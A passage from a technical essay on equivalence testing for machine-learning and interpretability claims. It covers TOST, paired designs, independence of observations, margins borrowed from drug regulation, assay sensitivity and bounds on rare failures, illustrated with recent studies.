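or about 215 prompts for H. Comparing two separate groups takes twice as many observations in each. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, to about 860 prompts.

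The assumption that the true change is zero is optimistic. If it is really −0.04, reaching 80% power takes about 430 prompts with a margin of 0.10 and about 15,500 with a margin of 0.05. If the true change is as large as the margin, no sample size will help, because the test is designed not to find equivalence in that case. Adding prompts and rechecking until the interval fits within the margin raises the error rate, unless the researcher uses intervals designed for repeated checking.

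Training a model again takes much more compute than running another prompt. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reexamines a comparison of two ways to train an image model, each run twice from different random starting points, or seeds. The comparison used AUROC to measure how well each model recognized unfamiliar kinds of images. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. The two methods' averages differed by 0.0056, which is less than the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times the width of the range the margin allows.

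Knopov and Shvai estimated from the variation between those runs that an experiment with two runs per method has about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take twelve runs per method if the methods are exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference is 0.0056. With so few runs, the original failure to show equivalence is weak evidence that the methods differ.

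These numbers are rough, because two runs are too few to measure how much runs vary. The true requirement could be anywhere from four to thousands, instead of twelve. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, but even that can be too few. They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seeds, using the pilot's variance to plan a second experiment. Most pilots underestimated the variance, so the power was 60% to 66% instead of 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the power to 78% to 80%, but needed about one and a half times as many runs.

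They also warn about occasional runs that fail outright. Five runs will often include no failures, so TOST can indicate equivalence far more than 5% of the time even when the true averages differ by more than the margin.

### Paired designs

The example with H depends on pairing. The researcher runs each prompt twice, once with H and once with P, and analyzes the change. This removes most of the variation between prompts, since some are much easier than others whichever component the network uses. The variance of the change is

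s² = s_H² + s_P² − 2r·s_H·s_P

where s_H and s_P are the standard deviations of the logit difference with H and with P, and r is the correlation between the two. If both standard deviations are 2 and r is 0.97, s is about 0.50. If the researcher instead used different prompts for H and P, they would need about 12,800 for each to match the precision of 400 pairs.

Pairing only helps if the two measurements rise and fall together. Training two different methods from the same seed doesn't guarantee this. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, runs that shared a seed had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. With only ten pairs, these could be due to chance, but if they are real, a paired experiment would need more runs than an unpaired one. Pairing is much better suited to replacing a component in a fixed network, because everything else about the two runs is identical.

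### What counts as one observation

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent observations. If observations are related, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the researcher may declare equivalence on too little evidence.

If a researcher measures KL divergence at 100 positions in each of 400 prompts, the 40,000 measurements are not independent, because tokens in the same prompt share its topic and wording. A simple solution is to average within each prompt and run the test on the 400 averages.

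Prompts can be related too, because researchers often generate them by filling in templates, such as "The capital of ... is". Suppose the 400 prompts come from 20 templates, with 20 prompts each, and the correlation between the changes on two prompts from the same template is 0.3. With m prompts per template, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1) × 0.3 times what it would be for independent prompts. For m = 20 this factor is 6.7, so the 400 prompts give about as precise an average as 60 independent ones. Running TOST on the 20 template averages gives a 90% interval of about (−0.152, 0.072), and P no longer passes. Even with unlimited prompts from the same templates, the interval would extend 0.106 to either side, which is more than the margin, so the researcher needs more templates.

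Training seeds matter if the claim is about more than one network. A researcher who claims only that P can replace H in this network doesn't have to train another. But if they claim that networks trained this way contain a head that P can replace, each trained network is one observation, however many prompts they run on it. Knopov and Shvai simulated the effect of ignoring this by computing 95% intervals for the difference between two training methods, resampling test images but not training runs. When results varied a lot between seeds, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help.

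Carmichael (2026) does this properly in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. Carmichael trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, to predict when a language model would do worse than its confidence suggested. To test whether linear and nonlinear probes did equally well, Carmichael averaged the difference in their performance over seeds within each of ten language models, then ran TOST on the ten averages. The two kinds of probe were equivalent within 0.03 on a correlation scale.

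In another of Carmichael's analyses, a test for differences between families of language models gave a p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ when every probe seed counted as an observation. A different test that used one average per model gave 0.053. Carmichael warns that the smaller p-value is misleading because seeds for the same model share data.

The result on probes applies only to nonlinear probes trained with the same settings as the linear ones. When Carmichael tuned the settings of the nonlinear probes, they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons. Lakens points out that an equivalence test supports equivalence only for the specific version of the hypothesis tested.

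*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a weaker design. Guo and colleagues gave twelve language models puzzles about rearranging lists, with and without a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning. The prompt improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and they reported equivalence within five points. However, they ran TOST on the average scores from three runs of each model, even though each run covered thousands of puzzles. The three runs were also not independent samples. Guo and colleagues had set the models to always choose the most likely token, so repeated runs differed only because of small irregularities in servers and hardware. That variation has little to do with how the result would change on new puzzles.

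Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the equivalence claim suggestive. They say a paired test on individual puzzles would have been better, but they had not kept a record linking each puzzle's results across the two conditions. Three nearly identical runs are poor evidence for their conclusion, but it may well be right. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles without the prompt and 29.1% with it. If these figures came from just 1,000 independent puzzles per condition, even an unpaired 90% interval for the difference would run from about −2.5 to 4.1 points, which is inside the margin.

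### Is TOST too cautious?

Some statisticians argue that TOST makes equivalence too hard to show. In *An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem*, Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) proved that TOST is biased in the technical sense that its chance of showing equivalence can be below 5% when two drugs really are equivalent. With noisy enough data, that chance approaches zero even if the drugs are identical. They constructed other tests that have the same limit on false positives and are always more powerful.

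Lakens replies that the gain in power is too small to justify the added complexity. The extra power also brings back the flaw that Schuirmann found in the power approach. The test can accept a difference in a noisy experiment that it would reject in a precise one. This happens because an unbiased test has to declare equivalence at least 5% of the time when the drugs are equivalent, however noisy the data, so it must accept a wider range of observed differences as the noise grows.

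TOST is too conservative mainly when samples are small. With 400 prompts and a true change of −0.04, it has about a 77% chance of showing equivalence. If the true change is at the edge of the margin, its error rate is almost exactly 5%, so a more complicated test could improve on it very little. A researcher who can run more prompts should do that instead of switching tests.

### The Bayesian alternative

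A more fundamental objection is that TOST doesn't give the probability that the difference is within the margin, which is what most people want to know. Researchers can calculate it with Bayesian methods. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about Δ before seeing the data. They update it with the data to get a posterior distribution, and add up the posterior probability inside the margin, which Bayesians call the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE.

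With a flat prior, under which all values of Δ are equally likely, the probability that P's effect is within the margin is about 73% after 40 prompts and 99% after 400. The 73% is more useful than the TOST result that equivalence was not shown, because the researcher can see from it that P is more likely than not to be good enough.

In this case, however, the two methods are closely related. With a flat prior, the posterior probability outside the margin is the sum of the two TOST p-values, which for 40 prompts is 0.23 + 0.04 = 0.27. Requiring a 95% probability inside the margin is therefore slightly stricter than TOST.

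The methods can differ much more with an informative prior. Suppose the researcher expects P to work well and chooses a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. After the same 40 prompts, the probability of equivalence is 98%, but the prior alone had already put it at 95%. If earlier experiments justify that prior, using it is sensible and reduces the number of prompts needed. Otherwise, the result gives someone who doubted P little reason to be convinced.

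Lakens suggests reporting both, because one describes what to believe and the other limits how often researchers will be wrong in the long run. Knopov and Shvai note that an earlier Bayesian method for comparing classifiers, by Benavoli and colleagues, doesn't control that error rate or provide a formula for the number of runs. Error control is especially valuable when a language model can easily write hundreds of candidate programs, since researchers then need to limit how many bad ones pass. The posterior probability also helps, particularly when TOST is inconclusive. Both methods still require researchers to choose a margin and count observations correctly.

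Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that whether to treat two drugs as equivalent is a decision, so it should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In a simple trial, this approach gave seriously different results from significance tests. The argument also applies to P, because a fixed 5% threshold ignores how much harm wrongly accepting P would do. That harm is small if the researcher is only choosing which heads to study next, but large if engineers will rely on P to predict what a deployed model does.

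A researcher can allow for this by choosing a stricter α when mistakes would be serious. That works less well for a published result, because its readers will use it for different purposes. Knopov and Shvai advise reporting the 90% interval next to the margin, so that readers who need a tighter margin can check whether the result still holds. With 400 prompts, for instance, P passes at any margin above about 0.081.

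## How large a difference may still count as equivalent

Whether P passes an equivalence test depends on the margin, and nothing so far justifies 0.10. If the margin is wide enough, any program counts as equivalent to any component. Researchers usually defend a margin by citing convention, natural variation between networks, the consequences of a mistake, or the effect of removing the component.

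### Convention

The best-known conventional margin is the 80–125% rule for generic drugs. It applies to both the total amount of the drug in people's blood over time and its peak concentration. The limits are reciprocals (0.80 = 1/1.25), so if one drug delivers 80% as much as the other, the other delivers 125% as much as the first.

The rule reflects a medical judgment that, for most drugs, differences of this size in blood levels don't matter to patients. Regulators set tighter limits for drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner for which small errors in dose can be dangerous.

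A researcher can borrow numerical limits for equivalence without the judgment that went into setting them. Suppose the network's average logit difference is 3 with head H in place and 2.96 when P replaces it. The second value is 98.7% of the first, which is well within the limits. But most of the logit difference comes from the rest of the network, so a researcher could delete many heads, one at a time, and the result would stay within the limits each time.

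Conventions can also conflict. In the late 1990s, American regulators usually accepted a new antibiotic if the confidence interval ruled out a cure rate more than 20 percentage points below the standard drug's, when the better drug cured 70% to 79% of patients. A European guideline proposed a limit of 10 points.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, also used a margin of 10 percentage points. They tested whether AI agents that plan before fixing a software bug do as well as agents that start work immediately. On a tight budget, planning lowered the success rate from 55.4% to 45.4%, a drop equal to the margin, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.50. Their internal protocol specified the margin, but they acknowledge that their records contain no rationale for it based on deployment costs or statistical power.

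That makes the result hard to interpret. A 10-point loss is almost a fifth of the bugs the agents would otherwise fix, which many users would consider a relevant difference. Judging by the published intervals, the experiment also had less than a one-in-five chance of showing equivalence even if the two methods were equally good, which a power calculation would have revealed.

### Natural variation

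Researchers can also base the margin on how much networks normally vary. Two networks that differ only in their training seed behave somewhat differently, as do two checkpoints saved at different points in one network's training. If people would happily use either network in such a pair, they have little reason to object to a program that changes a network's behavior by no more than the difference between the two.

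Carmichael chose the margin of 0.03 for comparing linear and nonlinear probes in roughly this way. Across the models tested, a probe's three best layers differed in score by less than 0.015, and Carmichael doubled that figure.

The margin depends heavily on which source of variation the researcher uses to set it. Carmichael's scores had a standard deviation across probe seeds of 0.001 in GPT-2 and 0.032 in Qwen 2.5 14B. Doubling these would give margins of 0.002 and 0.064. Scores can vary even more between checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, a small language model, the score fell from 0.315 early in training to below 0.15, then recovered to 0.246.

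A more basic objection is that natural variation can be harmful. If some seeds produce a network that leaks private data and others don't, a program that introduces leaks is still a bad replacement.

Networks that give similar outputs can also differ greatly inside. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, using different seeds but the same input and output weights. The networks gave almost the same outputs. But when McCann used the effects of ablating components in one network to predict those in the others, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. If the margin allowed for this much variation, a program would count as equivalent even if it badly misrepresented what individual components do.

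### Consequences

The most direct way to justify a margin is to ask what someone will do with the explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to use P to predict which of two answers the network will prefer. Lowering the logit difference by 0.10 reduces the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 10%, but it changes the preferred answer only if the right answer was ahead by less than 0.10. If that is true of 1% of prompts, and the engineer can tolerate that error rate, then a shift of 0.10 on every prompt is acceptable.

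The same explanation can have several uses, and a margin that is safe for replacing one head may be far too wide for replacing many. If replacing each head lowers the logit difference by 0.04 and the effects add up, replacing 50 heads lowers it by 2, which reduces the odds of the right answer by a factor of more than seven. A researcher who plans to replace many heads should start with the total acceptable change and divide it among them.

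### When deletion passes too

A margin can seem small by all these standards and still be larger than everything the component does. Suppose the researcher deletes H by zero ablation and runs the same 400 prompts. The logit difference changes by −0.05 on average, with the same standard deviation of 0.50:

| | H replaced with P | H deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 90% interval | (−0.081, 0.001) | (−0.091, −0.009) |
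| p-value, TOST with a margin of 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

Both pass. By the standard that supports P, a program that does nothing is also equivalent to H.

Drug trials have the same problem. When an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the standard one. They try to show that the new drug is not much worse, which they call non-inferiority. But the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) points out that two drugs can have similar results because both worked or because neither did. If the standard drug had no effect in the trial, even a tiny difference is no evidence that the new one works.

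A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a specified size between treatments. ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups, treats this as a condition for interpreting such trials. Trials can easily lack assay sensitivity. According to the FDA, even well-run trials of drugs for depression, anxiety or pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after heart attacks, only a few showed a significant benefit.

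Careless work can make two things look equivalent when they are not. In a drug trial, missed doses and bad measurements tend to hide differences between the drugs. This makes a trial that aims to show a difference more likely to fail, but it can make a non-inferiority trial succeed. An extreme case in interpretability is a bug that leaves H in place when the researcher thinks that P has replaced it, so the measured change is exactly zero.

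A test of P can also lack sensitivity if the prompts don't require H, the metric doesn't measure what H affects, or other components compensate when H is missing. If deleting H has little effect, the test therefore can't provide much support for P, although H may still be useful.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a three-group trial as scientifically ideal, with one group on the new drug, one on the standard drug and one on a placebo. Comparing the standard drug with the placebo tests assay sensitivity directly. This design is often unethical with patients, but a researcher studying a network can run every prompt with H, with P, and with H deleted.

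### Preserving a fraction of the effect

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the standard drug compared with a placebo. Ruling out a loss of M1 shows only that the new drug has some effect. M2 is the largest loss of the standard drug's effect that doctors would accept, and it can never exceed M1, even if they think a larger difference wouldn't matter.

One of the agency's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the standard drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. Regulators cautiously used 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and reteplase was approved.

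For H, M1 is about 0.05, so a margin of 0.10 is twice the largest this approach allows. P loses 0.04 of that 0.05, so it preserves only a fifth of H's effect. If the researcher requires that P lose at most 20% of that effect, the margin is 0.01, and P fails.

EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, commented on the 2010 draft of the FDA guidance that the choice of fraction is subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted regulators to require only M1. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not redefine M2. Requiring only M1 might be enough to show that a drug works, but it is too weak for a claim that H computes P, because a program could pass while reproducing almost nothing of what H does.

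EMA objects, more seriously, that preserving a fraction of an effect doesn't show that the remaining loss is acceptable. If deleting a head lowers the logit difference by 5, a program that preserves 80% of the head's effect still lowers it by 1, enough to reduce the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 2.7. The fraction also depends on how the researcher deletes the head. Zero ablation can do extra damage, which makes a mediocre program look good by comparison.

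The researcher should therefore base the margin on the consequences of a difference, but keep it within the chosen fraction of the deletion effect. If a change of 0.10 doesn't matter for the intended use, then neither does H on these prompts, and the researcher should report that instead of presenting P as an explanation.

Some researchers may want to allow a larger loss for a short, readable program. For drugs, the FDA says that an important advantage, such as better safety, can justify a larger M2, but the EMA rejects wider margins for advantages that a company merely expects and wants it to demonstrate them separately. The EMA's approach seems better for programs, since a researcher can report both the program's length and its loss and let readers weigh them.

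### Testing the fraction as a contrast

The margin of 0.01 assumes that the deletion effect is exactly 0.05. But its 90% interval runs from 0.009 to 0.091, so a fifth of it could be anything from about 0.002 to 0.018. To allow for this, the researcher can test both effects together. For each prompt, let x be the change when P replaces H, d the change when the researcher deletes H, and f the largest fraction that P may lose. Then calculate the contrast

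c = x − f·d

If deletion lowers the logit difference, P loses less than the fraction f only if the true average of c is above zero. With f = 0.2, the average in this sample is −0.04 + 0.01 = −0.03, which is on the wrong side. The variance of c is

s_c² = s_x² + f²·s_d² − 2f·r·s_x·s_d

where r is the correlation between the two changes. If r is 0.8, s_c is 0.42 and the 90% interval for the average runs from −0.065 to 0.005. P fails because the interval is not entirely above zero. It does include some positive values, though, so these prompts don't prove that P loses more than 20%.

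Equivalence also requires showing that P doesn't raise the logit difference by too much, so the average of x + f·d must be below zero. Both conditions can hold only if the average of d is negative. A program therefore can't truly satisfy them if deleting the component has no effect, so the test has a built-in check on assay sensitivity.

Setting f to 1 tests only whether P is better than deletion. The average of x − d is 0.01, with a 90% interval from −0.016 to 0.036, so P doesn't pass even this test. If deleting H had instead lowered the logit difference by 1.00, with the same spread and correlation, the same change of −0.04 would be strong support, because P would preserve 96% of the effect and pass easily at f = 0.2.

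Drug regulators have two ways of handling this uncertainty. The fixed-margin method, which they used for reteplase, sets M1 to the smallest effect in the 95% interval for the standard drug. For H, that is about 0.001, which leaves no usable margin. The synthesis method combines the uncertainty in both effects, as the contrast does. In effect, the fixed-margin method adds the two standard errors, while the synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller. Both methods assume that the standard drug works as well in the new trial as in earlier ones, but a researcher who deletes H on the same prompts doesn't need that assumption.

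Testing a component with such a small effect also takes many prompts. A program with no average effect but the same spread of 0.50 would need about 21,400 prompts for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.01. It is usually better to look for prompts on which H matters. EMA similarly allows companies to test equivalence in patients whose responses would reveal a difference more clearly. The researcher should choose the kind of prompt by measuring deletion effects on a separate sample, then limit the claim to that kind.

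### Margins chosen after seeing the data

With only 40 prompts, P failed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.10 because its 90% interval extended to −0.173. A researcher who then decided that only changes above 0.20 matter could declare equivalence. Anyone who sees the interval before choosing a margin can choose one that contains it, so no result would count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues could have declared equivalence this way with a margin of about 20 points.

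Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge in *What to Make of Equivalence Testing with a Post-Specified Margin?* (2021) that it is difficult to choose a margin in advance, since too small a margin leaves the test with little power and too large a margin makes the result meaningless. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) strongly discourages changing the margin later because it is hard to show convincingly that the data didn't influence the change. It also says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant difference, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin it can achieve.

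Researchers can calculate the margin from the data if they fix the rule in advance. For example, the rule could be "at most 20% of the deletion effect". Its value in logits isn't known until the experiment is over.

McCann set four numerical thresholds before analyzing the first bracket-tracking network. The KL divergence between the explanation and the network had to be below 0.0001, and the mean squared error between their weights below 0.001. The predicted effects of patching or ablating individual components had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99. McCann related the KL threshold to noise in the network's output probabilities and the weight threshold to about 1% of a typical weight, but didn't give a comparable reason for 0.99.

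The KL divergence was 0.000174, or 1.74 times the threshold, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. The explanation met the other three thresholds, but McCann calls these passes trivial. Setting a threshold in advance doesn't help if the explanation can't fail to meet it. Here the "explanation" was the trained network itself with its parts labeled, so its weights matched exactly, and the method for predicting the effects was mathematically bound to reproduce the measurements.

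McCann checked that the KL threshold could expose a bad explanation. A decoy that blurred neighboring bracket depths had a KL divergence of 0.226, almost 1,000 times that of the real explanation on the same sample. This is a good test of assay sensitivity for large errors, but it doesn't show how well the threshold detects subtle ones.

### Reporting the tightest margin

A researcher can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which the test would pass, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For P it is 0.081, which is more than the estimated effect of deleting H. The true average change will exceed the reported figure in at most 5% of studies. The researcher must still give a reason for calling the difference negligible.

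The European Medicines Agency warns that drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to repeating the test with ever smaller margins. This can raise the error rate if the trial also tests secondary outcomes, so companies should plan for it in advance. For a single outcome, the interval already provides the stated guarantee.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to study whether language models can tell when someone has altered their activations. Ferrara asked eight models whether anything had changed, sometimes after a real intervention and sometimes after a sham one. The main analysis covered 11,216 pairs of answers from two of the models. The AUROC for these pairs, the probability of ranking a real intervention above a sham one, was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The smallest margin that established equivalence at the 5% level was about 0.11 percentage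 points. Ferrara argues that an advantage this small is useless for monitoring, because it would mean ranking only about one extra pair in a thousand correctly. This argument relies on practical consequences, and it is convincing because the bound is so far below any useful level.

Ferrara also tested assay sensitivity by training one model to report interventions. In a new test, the model correctly identified all 100 real interventions and all 100 shams, so the experiment could detect a strong ability to introspect.

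The finding is still specific to what Ferrara measured. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence distinguished real interventions from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. The tightest margin also accounts only for sampling error. Ferrara excluded pairs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as reports of no change would have moved d′, another measure of detection, from 0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 32 times the size of the original estimate. Researchers who report a very tight margin should also show how much the result changes under other reasonable ways of scoring the data.

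## Average agreement, rare failures and untested inputs

All these margins apply to an average change, which can stay small even when P fails badly on a few inputs. On 400 prompts, P changed the logit difference by −0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and passed at a margin of 0.10. P would get the same average and standard deviation, and still pass, if it lowered the logit difference by 4 on four of those prompts and the changes on the other 396 averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.30. On those four prompts, a logit difference of 3 would fall to −1, and the network would give the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

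A tighter margin helps, but it can still miss failures. If P fails this badly on one prompt in 1,000, the average changes by only 0.004, and failures in opposite directions can cancel out completely.

### Average, population and individual equivalence

Statisticians have raised the same objection to tests of generic drugs. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace it to the biostatisticians Anderson and Hauck, who asked in 1990 whether two drugs that are equivalent on average are also equivalent in an individual patient. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains the difference by comparing new patients, who can start on any approved version of a drug, with patients who already take one version and need any replacement to work the same for them. Replacing H with P is like switching a patient who already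 takes the drug.

The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) gave a criterion for each idea. Let μ_T and μ_R be the average responses to the test drug and the reference drug, on a logarithmic scale. Average equivalence limits only the difference between them. Population equivalence also compares how much responses vary in total, with variances σ_T² and σ_R²:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²] / σ_R² ≤ limit

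Individual equivalence uses the variances within a single patient over repeated doses, σ_WT² and σ_WR², and adds σ_D², which measures how much the difference between the drugs varies from patient to patient:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + σ_WT² − σ_WR²] / σ_WR² ≤ limit

If the reference drug varies little, a fixed constant replaces the denominator.

To apply these criteria to P, treat each prompt as a patient. A network with fixed settings gives essentially the same output whenever it runs on the same prompt, so the variances within a prompt are zero. The numerator of the individual criterion is then the squared average change plus the variance of the change, which is simply the mean squared change. Suppose that the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, both with H and with P, and compare a version of P that closely follows H with one whose results are unrelated to H's:

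| | Correlation with H's results: 0.97 | Correlation with H's results: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Population criterion | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Mean squared change | 0.24 | 8.0 |

A program could scramble the results across prompts and still look nearly perfect by the average and population criteria. The scrambling would show up only in the mean squared change. Because that is also an average, it can be the same for four large failures as for many small changes.

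Schall and Endrenyi report that the FDA dropped individual equivalence from a 2003 guidance after critics called it a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem. Nobody had published a case of a drug that passed the average test and then failed in patients. According to the FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), regulators no longer use the individual criterion and use the population criterion mainly for certain laboratory tests. The final version (2026) replaced the 2001 guidance.

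Individual differences do occur. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites a study of the immunosuppressant cyclosporine. The generic passed on average, but 18% of the individual ratios for total exposure and 38% of those for peak concentration were below 0.80. Some of these low ratios are probably due to ordinary day-to-day variation in how a person absorbs the same drug.

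The good record of average equivalence in medicine only weakly supports using it on P. Two versions of a drug contain the same active ingredient, which limits how differently they can act. P and H may have nothing in common except similar behavior on the prompts tested. There is also no comparable record for programs that replace parts of networks.

### Bounding the share of failures

A researcher can instead require that P fail on no more than a stated share of inputs. Statisticians proposed a similar rule for drugs, requiring two products to be equivalent in at least a stated proportion of patients. The drug rule avoids a problem that *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* criticizes in the population and individual criteria, where a lower variance can make up for a difference in averages.

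The researcher first has to define a failure, for example as any prompt on which P changes the network's preferred answer. The margin used for the average is usually too strict for individual prompts. If the changes follow a normal distribution with an average of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.50, about 84% of prompts change by more than a margin of 0.10 in either direction.

Suppose the researcher then tests n independent random inputs and sees k failures. The exact upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate q at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

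Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. Palumbo and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals to estimate ε, the share of inputs on which their programs and networks disagree.

With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = −3.00, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so q is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The standard formula for a proportion's confidence interval is useless here, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. With zero failures, it gives an interval of zero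 width, which would mean that the failure rate is known to be exactly zero.

If P doesn't fail on any of 300 random prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.99%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the researcher needs 29,956 prompts without a failure, and more if any failures occur:

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 300 inputs | Inputs needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
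| 0 | 0.99% | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 3.5% | about 105,000 |

As with TOST, the researcher has to choose the sample size in advance. P's failure rate also has to be well below the limit for P to have a good chance of passing. If P fails on one prompt in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 prompts without a failure. If it fails on one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

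For zero failures in 300 prompts, software often reports an upper bound of 1.2% instead of 0.99%. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, but with zero failures only the upper end can be wrong, which makes it a 97.5% bound.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled, because q is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution causes a failure. If legal contracts make up 1% of that distribution, an overall failure rate of one in 10,000 can include a rate of one in 100 on contracts. Someone who uses P only on contracts could then see 100 times as many failures as the bound seems to allow. If the distribution contains no contracts, no sample from it, however large, gives a bound for them.

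### Matching on familiar inputs and failing on new ones

Several studies have found that descriptions of a network fail on new kinds of input. For example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with dates, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. The 25 neurons that the researchers annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

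This happens partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, where nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences that score highest along any direction therefore often have something in common. Randomly chosen directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets.

A more direct test than describing a neuron's strongest examples is to replace part of a network with a simplified version and compare the two networks' predictions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the attention head in the second layer by keeping only a few dimensions of its queries and keys. With as few as four dimensions, the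 simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On structures missing from the training data, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers.

They also tried putting all of the head's attention on its highest-scoring token, much as P rounds 95% up to 100%. This worked well on new structures, but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplification can therefore make a network look better or worse at handling new inputs than it is.

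Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models they had trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one head that seemed to help copy earlier words, 75% of predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. They had used training data to choose which dimensions to keep, so more varied data might have reduced some of the gaps.

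The network itself may also behave differently on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a network could get every answer right either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. Some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. These networks could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples there wrong. A program could therefore describe such a network correctly on all familiar inputs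 and still mispredict its output on new ones.

Li and colleagues also ablated attention by forcing every head to spread it evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by an average of only 0.6%, but the effect on new strings was often large, and the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. A component that seems unnecessary on one set of prompts may therefore matter a great deal on another.

Internal evidence still helped predict behavior, since networks with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But removing the attention patterns of one common type of these heads made networks follow the rule more often, so those heads were suppressing the behavior that their presence predicted. This result is encouraging for predicting what a network will do, but it doesn't support a claim about mechanism. The researchers also knew which rules to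 look for and had hundreds of networks to compare, which is rarely true of a large language model.

Hayes and colleagues had more success with their attention programs, which they wrote using simple stories. Replacing 30–40% of heads with these programs did not significantly reduce performance on six sets of reasoning questions. However, these are average scores, which can hide rare failures.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) searched a model the size of GPT-2 for small circuits that choose the right closing bracket or quotation mark. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but failed on nine of 256 new prompts, or 3.5%. If the first 256 had been fresh random prompts, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.2% on its failure rate. The bound doesn't apply to prompts that helped to choose the circuit, because a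 search through many circuits can find one that happens to fit them.

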